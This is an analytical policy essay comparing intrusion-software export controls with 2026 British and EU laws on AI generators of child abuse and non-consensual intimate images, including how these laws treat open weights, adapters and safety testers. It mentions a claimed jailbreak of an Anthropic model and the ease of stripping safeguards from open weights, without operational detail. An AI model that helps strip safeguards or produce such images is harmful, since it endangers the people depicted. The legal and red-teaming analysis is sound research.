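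Prosecution seems to have been the most effective use of the export control, although this judgment rests on one case. FinFisher's managers allegedly invented a customs office, which suggests that they took the German rule seriously and expected a refusal. The rule failed to prevent the sale but helped to close the company, which became insolvent about seven years after the contract. By then, FinSpy had reached Turkish phones.

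These results depended on how the spyware trade is organized. Commercial spyware comes from companies with managers, bank accounts, contracts worth millions and customers who need continuing support. Prosecutors can seize the accounts and charge the managers. A person who uploads an adapter for an image generator may have no company, contracts or customers, and may make no money from it.

### The export control on two AI models in June 2026

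In 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to AI models because of their ability to help with hacking. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in a letter that its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign person inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had acted after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

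Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that day, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this was the only way to be sure of complying, since the order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be about Fable 5, whereas the official had spoken of Mythos. The technique it had seen was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, that other public models could find them too, and that defenders do such work every day. It had an obvious commercial interest in this account,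 and the government did not publish its evidence. The dispute is much like the one over penetration-testing tools, because a request to find and fix a flaw looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from somebody planning an attack.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day. The episode lasted less than three weeks, too short to show whether the control kept hacking ability from anyone. It did show how quickly such an order can take effect when one company runs the model on its own servers. The department also treated a foreigner's access to a model on American servers as something it could control, which settled, for these two models, a question that divides European licensing officials.

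The Atlantic Council says that the government then went back to letting AI companies decide which customers to serve, and that this is already failing in a way familiar from the spyware trade. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but American export law did not extend the restrictions on AI to their subsidiaries. The institute would keep export controls, and recommends that governments also trace resellers, owners and investors, and follow the people who move from one restricted company to the next. Each of these measures works only if the supplier knows, or can find out, who its customers are.

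## How British and European law defines a forbidden image generator

Export licensing depends on sellers knowing their buyers, and people who publish undressing tools usually don't. In 2026 British and European legislators instead banned some image generators regardless of the customer, and they defined those generators in three ways. Section 46A of Britain's Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers things made or adapted to create CSAM. Section 66I of the same Act covers making or supplying something that a reasonable person would consider to be for creating fake intimate images. The EU's AI Act bans generators whose purpose is to produce NCII or CSAM, and those that will predictably produce them because their safeguards are inadequate.

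Parliament added both British sections through the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Both create supply offences, but section 46A also punishes possession, so it partly works like a capability rule.

### Things made or adapted to create CSAM

Section 46A makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating CSAM or facilitating its creation, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so weights, adapters and websites can all qualify. The images don't have to be realistic or show an identifiable child, because the section incorporates an older law on "prohibited images" that also covers drawings.

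The possession offence depends on what the generator was made or adapted for, not on what its holder plans to do. Someone who downloads an ordinary image model intending to make CSAM with it does not yet possess a forbidden generator, because nobody made or adapted the model for that use. Adapting it for that use is an offence, and so is knowingly keeping a copy of the adapted version. Police who find that version on a suspect's computer would not need to find any images or prove who adapted it. People accused of possession have a defence if the file arrived unrequested and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People accused of possession or supply also have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was. Neither defence applies to making or adapting a generator.

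Parliament has passed the section 46A offence, but in late July 2026 the UK government's legislation website still marked it as prospective, with no start date, although ministers had brought section 66I into force a month earlier. Until section 46A takes effect, it remains legal in itself to hold a model adapted to produce CSAM, though the images are illegal.

The UK government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to produce CSAM. But section 46A has no exemption for developers and does not contain the word "specifically". It also covers making a forbidden thing, which the factsheet's summary of the offence omits.

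The assurance is still probably right for the developer of a general image model, because of the words "for use". A company that trains a model to draw anything has not made it for creating CSAM, even if some customers misuse it and the company later finds out. But Parliament did not define "for use", or say whether the criminal purpose has to be the only one. Suppose a developer learns that many users of her adult model make images of children with it, and she releases an update that does what those users asked for. A prosecutor could argue that she adapted the model for that use, even if she calls the update a general improvement. The court would have to decide from the words of the Act, and the factsheet would not bind it.

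### What a reasonable person would consider

Section 66I has been in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning fake but realistic intimate images of an adult. The maximum sentence is three years. Company directors and managers can be convicted alongside the company if they agreed to the offence or connived at it. The section also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

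Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the generator for creating intimate images. They do not have to prove what the maker intended. The circumstances presumably include the generator's name, advertising, sample pictures and training material. The owner of an undressing site therefore can't escape liability by stating that the service is for artists.

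The new offence covers every intimate image generator, including AI models, whether or not the people in the pictures consented, as the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) confirm in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Consent matters only to the defence, which requires defendants to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the generator from being used to create images of people without their consent. A company that lets adults generate nude pictures of themselves has made a generator under the section. To avoid conviction, it would have to prove that it did everything reasonable to stop customers from uploading a picture of somebody else.

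This defence suits hosted generators, whose operators can check customers' identities, keep logs and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights can include safeguards and forbid abuse in the licence but can't stop users from removing the safeguards. A prosecutor could argue that keeping the model on a server would have been a reasonable step. The defendant could reply that Parliament asked for precautions with the thing supplied, and that not supplying it isn't a precaution. This dispute would arise only if a reasonable person thought the model was for creating intimate images, so publishers of general models have less reason to worry.

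Hanson and Levitt also write in their letter that the ban on undressing tools will target the individuals and companies who design and supply them. The UK government's promise in the factsheet not to criminalise developers therefore applies only to section 46A. Section 66I is meant to punish developers who train models for undressing people.

Section 66I does not make possession an offence. A man who trains an adapter at home to produce nude pictures of a colleague commits the offence by making it, even if he never shares it or generates a picture. A friend who downloads and keeps the adapter does not commit this offence, though he would commit a different one by generating a picture of her. Parliament may have treated CSAM generators differently because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to hold one, whereas some adults make intimate pictures of themselves or of consenting partners.

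### The EU ban

The EU ban adds two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of prohibited AI practices. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate CSAM. The exact wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up* (Stanciuc, 2026), and it has applied since 2 December.

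The Act calls whoever places an AI system on the market its provider, and a provider can breach either entry in one of two ways. The simpler way is to offer a system with abusive output as its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. The evidence is therefore mostly what the provider has published, such as a website that advertises undressing.

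A provider that advertises something else, or nothing, can still breach the ban if its system meets all of these conditions:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make abusive output reasonably foreseeable.
- Users can reproduce that output, so it isn't a fluke.
- They can do so "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that would reliably prevent the abuse and correct misuse that people observe or report.

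This part of the ban is a duty to add safeguards, because a provider that adds adequate ones stays within the law. It would probably have applied to Grok in January 2026 if it had been in force. Grok was not advertised for undressing people, but that use was foreseeable, it was reproducible, as millions of images showed, and users did not have to modify anything.

But the ban would have covered only some of those images. The legislators' explanatory notes, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, limit it to realistic depictions of sexual activity or of body parts such as genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Pictures of women in bikinis are outside the ban unless they also reveal those parts, and so are pictures of the leotards and one-piece swimsuits that Conger and colleagues found Grok still producing after X changed the service. The notes also exclude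 cartoonish bodies, people who can't be identified, virtual clothes fitting that exposes nothing, and edits to an existing nude picture that don't make it more revealing.

Unlike section 66I, the EU ban makes consent part of the definition. A company may offer a service for making nude pictures of consenting adults, but the legislators expect it to be able to collect that consent reliably and prove it.

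### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, but a small firm with an annual turnover of €400,000 from an undressing site could be fined no more than €28,000. Such a firm may regard the fine as a business expense, whereas in England its owner could go to prison. EU countries can still prosecute under their own criminal law.

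National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission handles those built into the largest online platforms. Grok seems to fall into both categories. National authorities will probably have to handle most small undressing sites, many of which operate from outside the EU.

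### Open-source licences, models and systems

The AI Act does not apply to most AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Article 2(12) withdraws this exemption from any system that falls under Article 5. A developer therefore can't make a banned undressing program lawful by publishing its code. The export control on intrusion software, by contrast, exempts software in the public domain however dangerous it is.

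A developer who publishes weights can still argue that the ban doesn't apply, first because weights alone are not an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It defines a general-purpose AI model separately, as something that developers can build into many different systems, and Article 5 mentions only systems. A weights file generates nothing until a program loads it. If the developer supplies the weights with a ready-to-run program, the two together look much more like a system.

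In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* ("The EU now regulates what AI may create"), an article for the Swedish digital rights site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) agrees that the ban does not obviously cover distributing weights alone. But he considers anyone who makes an adapter for undressing people to be the provider of a banned system, which would make uploading the adapter illegal. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because an adapter is even less complete than a model. A court might reach his conclusion by treating the adapter, the base model and the free software that runs them as one system, whose purpose the adapter's maker chose.

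The Act bans placing a prohibited system on the market, which means first supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers probably meets this condition, but a hobbyist who posts an adapter anonymously may not. The Act also bans putting such a system into service, which means supplying it for first use to a "deployer" or for the provider's own use, whether or not the activity is commercial. However, people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, so a hobbyist who supplies an adapter to other hobbyists may fall outside both parts of the ban. The British offences have no such gap, because they don't require commercial activity.

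The phrase "significant technical modification" may matter most to companies that publish general models. Removing the safeguards from open weights takes little effort. If it is not a significant modification, a developer is responsible for what its model can do without them. If it is, the developer's responsibility ends when a user removes them. Adapters raise the same problem, since loading one may take a user seconds but can add an ability that the developer deliberately left out. This modification is trivial if judged by the user's effort but large if judged by the change in what the model can produce. The explanatory notes repeat the phrase but give no way to measure significance.

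One passage in the notes suggests that legislators expected the ban to affect some open releases. It says that what a provider must do when people get round its safeguards depends on how it released the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example, which would be strange if such releases were always outside the ban. The passage also suggests that regulators won't expect a developer to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

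On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which supplement its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Anyone may comment on the draft until 8 January 2027. For people who publish weights, almost nothing else in the final version will matter as much as whether and where it separates models from systems. National authorities will probably follow the Commission's reading, but the Commission describes the existing guidelines as non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Developers deciding this winter whether to release a model have to rely on the definitions in the Act.

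### Five examples

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general image model with safeguards. A volunteer fine-tunes it on lawful pornography and posts the result for free. A fan trains an adapter on an adult actress's publicity photographs, under her name, so that the model can draw her in any scene. Somebody else runs a paid website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, such services offer the first few pictures for free and require only an email address and an ordinary portrait. A repository stores the general model, the adult version, the adapter and a copy of the website's software, all uploaded by its users.

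The table applies the three tests to these examples, on the assumption that section 46A is in force.

| Example | Section 46A (CSAM) | Section 66I (intimate images of adults) | EU ban on providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Outside: the company did not make it for CSAM | Probably outside: a reasonable person would see a general tool | Unclear: weights alone may not be a system, and the safeguards may not be adequate |
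| Adult version | Outside, unless somebody adapted it for images of children | Unclear: depends on whether a reasonable person would think it was for pictures of real people | Unclear: the same doubts, and the volunteer may not be acting commercially |
| Adapter of the actress | Outside: she is an adult | Unclear: depends on how and where the fan offers it | Unclear: it is not a complete system, and the fan may not be acting commercially |
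| Undressing website | Unclear: the owner may not have made it for pictures of children, but it may work on them | Covered, unless the owner proves that he took all reasonable steps | Banned, unless it reliably obtains the consent of the people shown |
| Repository | Outside if it does not know what it holds and removes forbidden files promptly when it finds out | Outside on the same conditions | Unclear: it did not develop the files and may not be the first to supply them |

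Seven of the fifteen answers are unclear, and four of those are in the EU column. The three tests are clearest for the two extreme cases, a company that charges per picture to digitally undress people and a company that publishes a general-purpose tool. They are least clear about the free files that volunteers make and share, although those files are what make a locally run generator useful for abuse.

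The adult version and the adapter show why. Neither is clearly forbidden, but together they can produce realistic pornography of the actress. Section 66I covers anyone who combines them for that purpose, since they have adapted a thing to create intimate images of her. The volunteer and the fan may have done nothing wrong, and each one's file has innocent uses.

Under section 66I, whether supplying a file is an offence can depend on where and how someone offers it. If the fan posts the adapter in a gallery of film posters, a reasonable person would probably see a tool for fan art. If another user copies the same file to a forum for sexual deepfakes and illustrates it with nude samples, a reasonable person would think that this user is supplying it to create intimate images, and only this user has committed an offence. Under section 46A, however, a file that somebody made to create CSAM remains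 forbidden wherever it goes and however a later supplier describes it.

### Criticism of the EU ban

Alexandersson mainly objects that the EU now regulates the technology's ability to create content as well as the distribution of that content. He also argues that a tool can hardly detect whether someone has consented, and that companies threatened with enormous fines will block too much. He thinks legislators may later use the same controls against other kinds of content, and that users may switch to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

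The legislators anticipated some of this. The notes say that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. In them, the legislators defend the ban as a justified and narrow limit on free expression, because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers of general tools. This is a good defence for hosted generators, whose operators can keep the ability and control its use, but a weaker one for open weights. If every safeguard can be removed after publication, a rule against releasing a model without safeguards comes close to a rule against releasing it at all.

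Consent poses a similar problem. A hosted service can ask the person in the picture to prove their identity and agree, so its software doesn't need to recognise consent. Someone who publishes weights can't do this for every user. Alexandersson's warning about over-blocking is plausible, but the ban is only days old and there is no evidence yet of its effect.

Other critics think EU law does too little. For *Targeted and Ignored*, an October policy brief from Agora Digital, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, and concluded that deepfake pornography depicts or is associated with one in six of the women. "Associated" matters here because the researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight members,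 all women. The other results included old search listings and sites that authorities had already taken down.

Another 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover such sites, as well as the misuse of open-weight models. But a gateway site generates nothing, so it is probably not an AI system, and its owner is not obviously the provider of the app. Section 66I seems better suited, because a "thing" can be a service and the offence extends to "facilitating" the creation of intimate images. A prosecutor could argue that this covers a page that presents a named woman's portrait beside a link to an undressing tool.

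The AI Act already meets some of the demands for rules on open weights. Its open-source exemption doesn't protect a banned system, and it also bans some uses of lawful systems to create this material. A gap remains for adapters and bare weights that people share non-commercially. The ban's effects are also not immediately visible to victims. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but the figure is a useful baseline for measuring it.

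### Comparison with the definition of intrusion software

The export control treats a testing console and a spyware server alike because they perform the same functions. Section 46A avoids this because it defines a forbidden generator by the purpose it was made for. A general image model may be able to produce everything a forbidden one can, but it remains legal if its developer made it for something else.

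A purpose test would not have worked well for spyware. If Wassenaar members had controlled only software made for unlawful surveillance, the controls would have spared penetration testers, but they would also have missed most spyware companies. NSO and its competitors say that they build their products to help governments catch criminals and terrorists, and their customers do sometimes use them for that. A purpose test is most effective when nobody can plausibly claim a lawful purpose. Almost nobody outside law enforcement and authorised testing can do so for CSAM, but more people can for intimate images of adults.

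Section 66I partly repeats the mistake for adults, because it covers a service for consenting adults as well as one for undressing strangers, much as entry 4.D.4, the export control on intrusion software, covers a testing product whoever the customer is. An exporter can apply for a licence and get an answer before the sale, but the owner of an image service has to decide alone what "all reasonable steps" means, and a court may later disagree. The EU ban is closer to the note that exempts software updaters from the export control if they operate only with the device owner's authorisation. Both allow a risky function when the supplier has built in a check for permission.

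The definition of intrusion software describes particular technical methods and so misses some attacks. The image laws mostly describe the resulting picture, so a new method of generating pictures would not make them obsolete. The EU's restriction to AI systems is an exception, and it resembles the decision by Wassenaar members not to list intrusion software itself. Leaving out the software probably mattered little, but leaving out weights would matter a great deal, since they are the expensive part of an image generator.

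The British and EU rules close the largest gap in the export control, because publishing a forbidden generator openly does not make it lawful. An EU court can also settle what the EU definition means for all 27 member states, while Wassenaar has no such court.

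## Effects on security research and safety testing

Security researchers break into software to learn what an attacker could do, and safety testers try to make image models produce what they should refuse. Both groups behave much like wrongdoers, so a rule aimed at wrongdoers' tools can stop their work too. An unclear or broad rule can also have a chilling effect, where people give up lawful activity for fear of breaking it. Security researchers warned of this in 2015, when the United States first tried to adopt the control on intrusion software.

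### The American proposal of 2015

The US Commerce Department published its draft rule on 20 May 2015 and invited comments for two months. Exporters would have needed a licence to send a listed item to any country except Canada. The department based its list on Wassenaar's but interpreted it broadly, treating unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology. It planned to generally refuse licences for products that had or supported rootkits or zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about). Applicants would have had to provide the relevant source code on request, and almost none of the usual licence exceptions would have applied.

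American export law made the draft harsher because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. CyberSecPolitics, a blog by a critic from the American security industry, points out that other Wassenaar members have no such rule on "deemed exports". Under the draft, an engineer in California might have needed a licence to explain an unpublished exploit to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

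The department received more than 250 comments, nearly all of them critical. Korzak describes a broad coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups that argued the rule would disrupt the everyday work of defending networks. They were particularly concerned about three practices.

The draft controls would have affected how researchers share exploits across borders. People who find a flaw often write a short exploit to prove that it is real, and the manufacturer may be in another country. The researcher might have needed a licence to email the exploit to the manufacturer, but not to post it online where criminals could also get it, because published software and technology are exempt. The draft would therefore have made it easier to publish an exploit than to report it privately, which is safer.

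Critics also worried about the effect on bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its products. The reports come from all over the world, and the company's engineers usually have to reply with technical questions and details. Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, was among the draft's most prominent opponents.

Multinational companies had the same difficulty with internal communication. Google's security staff discuss flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person, across offices in many countries. The company estimated that it would have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

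Within days of the comment deadline, the department said it would write a new version. In December, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to intervene, and early in 2016 the administration decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar entry itself. The dispute also hurt people whom governments were spying on. Korzak notes that security concerns overshadowed the original human rights concerns in the United States for several years, and that the impasse delayed international work on spyware.

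### Documented and predicted harm

The best-known case of actual disruption happened in Japan, which had already adopted the entry. Hewlett-Packard was due to sponsor the mobile-phone edition of the Pwn2Own contest in Tokyo in November 2015 but withdrew two months before. Pwn2Own entrants break into phones and browsers using unpublished exploits, and the sponsor pays the winners, takes the exploits and reports the flaws to the manufacturers. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the host conference, said that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the new export rules and had found the uncertainty too great. Foreign entrants would have brought their exploits into Japan, and HP would have sent them out again, so the company faced licensing questions in several countries at once.

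Ruiu held a contest without HP, and Pwn2Own returned to Tokyo in October 2016 under a new sponsor, Trend Micro, which is based there and had bought the HP unit behind the contest. This was before Wassenaar members adopted their exemptions for researchers, so the control evidently didn't make such a contest impossible. HP's withdrawal in 2015 is good evidence that the rules were expensive to understand in their first year, but weaker evidence that they did lasting harm.

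The control also seems to have influenced at least one piece of academic work. Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University, published his 2015 dissertation on bypassing a Microsoft security tool but left out the working exploits, citing both the Wassenaar control and his university's ethics rules. The control's exemption for software in the public domain would probably have covered the exploits once published, so this was a chilling effect in the strict sense, where a rule deters people from doing something it allows.

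The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed more than 400 security researchers in 2016 about reporting flaws. About 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a manufacturer. That figure covers every kind of legal threat, including lawsuits by the manufacturer, so it is weak evidence about the effect of export licensing in particular.

The larger claims were predictions. Google estimated its number of licence applications on the assumption that the department would apply the draft literally, but the department never applied it. The blog CyberSecPolitics warned in 2018 that export controls act on a country's industry like "a chronic but fatal disease". It argued that even start-ups now have foreign customers, so they have to pay for advice on export law before they know whether it affects them. Even an automatic licence that only requires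 the company to file reports imposes this cost. The argument is plausible, but the blog supports it only with anecdotes, and its author sold security products.

European experience is a rough check on these predictions. The entry was binding in the EU for three years before members agreed the exemptions, and no comparable backlash followed. Korzak found that the European debate was about how much weight to give human rights. European researchers may have been less organised, or may have ignored the control. But the contrast suggests that much of the American alarm came from what the Commerce Department added, especially the presumption of refusal and the rule on deemed exports. The control may still have discouraged a good deal of research unnoticed, since there would be no record of projects that were never started.

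### The repairs of 2017 and 2021

In December 2017 Wassenaar members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Governments can still check that anyone relying on either exemption meets its terms. Members also narrowed the control on software and equipment by replacing a vague reference to "operation" and "communication" with "command and control".

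The exemptions depend on what somebody is doing and why, so a teenager who reports a bug gets the same protection as Google. But the recipient must be responsible for a remedy, so the exemptions don't obviously protect two researchers in different countries who privately compare attack techniques. They also cover only technology. Exploits and testing products that count as software for delivering or commanding intrusion software remain on the list, which is why CyberSecPolitics objected that "adding an exception to a technology control does not fix the software control".

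The United States went further when it finally adopted the amended entries in October 2021. The Commerce Department kept a licence requirement for every country except Canada, then created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which covers most transactions. Exporters who meet its conditions don't have to apply for anything. The rule took effect in March 2022, with these main conditions:

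| Recipient | Whether the exception applies |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals in most countries | Yes |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No |
| Government bodies, or people acting for them, in countries that raise security, weapons or embargo concerns, such as China | No, apart from limited cases in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private recipients in China and other countries of highest concern | Only for vulnerability disclosure, incident response, sharing with foreign nationals inside the United States, or favoured recipients such as banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies |

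The exception also doesn't apply, whoever the recipient is, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the item against a computer system without its owner's or administrator's permission. This condition allows an export for a penetration test that a French bank has commissioned, but not a sale to a buyer who the seller knows plans to break into a journalist's phone. The technical definition of intrusion software can't separate these cases.

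Microsoft objected to the condition about people acting for governments. A researcher abroad may work for a government without saying so, and the company argued that it would have to investigate people before discussing flaws with them. The department kept the condition in its final rule of May 2022.

The evidence on how well these repairs have worked is mostly indirect. The 2021 rule drew far fewer complaints than the 2015 draft, which suggests that the exception answered the main objections. The small number of European licence applications for intrusion software shows that researchers there do not routinely seek permission, though some may not apply when they should. Officials still disagree about whether exploits are on the list at all, and neither exemption settles the question.

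### Why testing an image model can be a crime

A security researcher can practise on a computer she owns or has permission to attack. Similarly, a tester can check whether a model will remove a person's clothes in a photograph by using a photograph of a consenting adult. Nobody can give such consent for CSAM, so a tester who asks a model for it makes an illegal image whenever the safeguards fail.

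In Britain, a person charged with possessing CSAM can plead a legitimate reason, so the law firm CMS slightly overstates the law in *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025) when it says that creating or possessing CSAM is an offence regardless of intent. The offence of making an image has no such general defence, only narrow ones, such as proving that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The IWF points out that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images, for example while checking a model for something else.

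Companies therefore use substitute tests, such as checking how a model handles lawful adult material to infer how it would handle illegal requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, calls such methods "indirect and imperfect" in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, recommends that testers imitate abusers' real behavior while staying within the law, but testers cannot fully do both for CSAM.

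### The British testing defence

The UK government included a remedy in the Crime and Policing Act. The first version of the bill would have let ministers authorise tests for CSAM only, but in November 2025 the government widened the power to cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. Hanson (2025) explained the change in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, writing that developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a repair had worked.

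Under section 111 of the Act, ministers can make regulations that give authorised people a defence to a list of offences. The defence can cover investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as a charity might when examining a suspicious adapter. It can also cover testing whether a technology could be used to create such material, as a company might before releasing its own model. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover their costs, and make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable with a fine.

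The Act does not say who qualifies. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child protection charities such as the IWF, and promises a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations". Hanson told the House of Lords that both Houses would have to approve the regulations and that testers would face rigorous oversight (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

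Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations, and they do not appear to have made any. Until they do, nobody has the new defence, and testers remain in the legal position that Hanson described in 2025 as a danger to them.

The list of offences in section 112 also has a gap. It includes section 46A, on CSAM generators, but not section 66I, on generators of intimate images of adults. If an authorised tester fine-tuned a model to see how easily it could be turned into an undressing tool, then passed the result to a colleague, the testing defence could protect her for any image she made, but not for making or supplying the tool. She would have to argue that a reasonable person would see the model as a test and not a generator, or prove that she took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. Ministers can add section 66I to the list by regulation,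 without a new Act.

### The narrower defences in sections 46B and 66J

Both generator offences also have their own defences, in sections 46B and 66J. These protect members of the intelligence agencies and people who work for Ofcom or assist it in its online safety duties. They also protect anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world, or for criminal proceedings.

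The crime-prevention defence is not limited to a list of approved people, so an academic or a journalist could use it. A researcher who downloads a model that offenders have adapted, and works out how to detect its output, has a good argument that this was done to prevent crime. But the researcher would have to prove it, and section 46B had not come into force by late August, so no court has ruled on how far it extends.

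Sections 46B and 66J would also protect him only against the generator offences. If he ran the model and it produced CSAM, he would need the stricter defence to the older offence of making an image, under which he must prove that making the image was necessary. He could examine the file, compare its weights with the original model's or trace who uploaded it, but he could not safely generate images with it, which would show most directly what the model does.

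### The European Union and the United States

The explanatory notes to the EU's ban on CSAM generators address testing. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban should not prevent anyone from supplying or using a system where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from a 2011 EU directive, which requires member states to punish CSAM offences committed "without right" and so leaves room for legitimate conduct. The notes give as examples criminal investigations by the authorities and the legitimate use of a system for "red-teaming and evaluation", meaning deliberate attempts to make it produce harmful output.

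The example in the notes describes an activity and doesn't require testers to be on a government list. But the notes are not binding on their own, and they protect testers only from the AI Act's ban. Whether a tester commits a crime still depends on national law. German law, for example, exempts people who obtain or possess CSAM solely to carry out official or professional duties, but it does not exempt producing it. The example also covers only tests of whether a system complies with the ban, so a university that wanted to generate images to train a detector could not rely on it.

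The notes treat safeguards as adequate only if they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" abusive output. A developer may therefore have to show a regulator that its safeguards work, even though the country's criminal law forbids the most convincing demonstration.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has asked the US Congress to create a safe harbour that would legally protect companies that test their models for CSAM, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. She repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. In the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current laws don't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

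American law has a defence for people who possess fewer than three images of child sexual abuse and promptly destroy or report them. It might help someone who generated one by accident, but not a team that has to try thousands of requests to measure how often a filter fails.

In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Anderegg* made the law more lenient, but in a way that hardly helps safety testers. The case concerned a Wisconsin man charged with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse images. All three judges held that the constitution protects possession at home of generated images that show no particular child, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a summary by the campaign group PACT. The production and distribution charges were not part of the appeal and remained. Testers have to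 produce images, usually at work, and often have to show them to colleagues, so the decision protects them less than it protects a private collector.

### Who remains exposed

Companies' own rules also often forbid testing of hosted generators. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), whose researchers report experiencing the problem themselves, notes that usage policies generally ban attempts to elicit undesirable output, even where that output is lawful. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The signatories pointed out that people who test ordinary software have companies' promises not to sue, established norms for reporting flaws, and a 2022 Justice Department policy that prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research.

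Boucher, an independent tester, told the US Copyright Office that weak protection had "a real chilling effect" on such work. He was seeking an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, so his complaint concerns copyright law, not CSAM. It is also one person's account, given in support of a change that would have benefited him. Open weights remove part of this problem, since a researcher who runs a model on her own computer has no account that a company can close. Criminal law is the main risk for people who test generators locally.

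Academics are the most obvious group left out of the British scheme as the government has described it. Section 111 does not prevent ministers from authorising a university, but they have spoken of companies and charities. A doctoral student with a new idea for detecting adapted models would probably need her university to apply, pay any fee and accept inspection.

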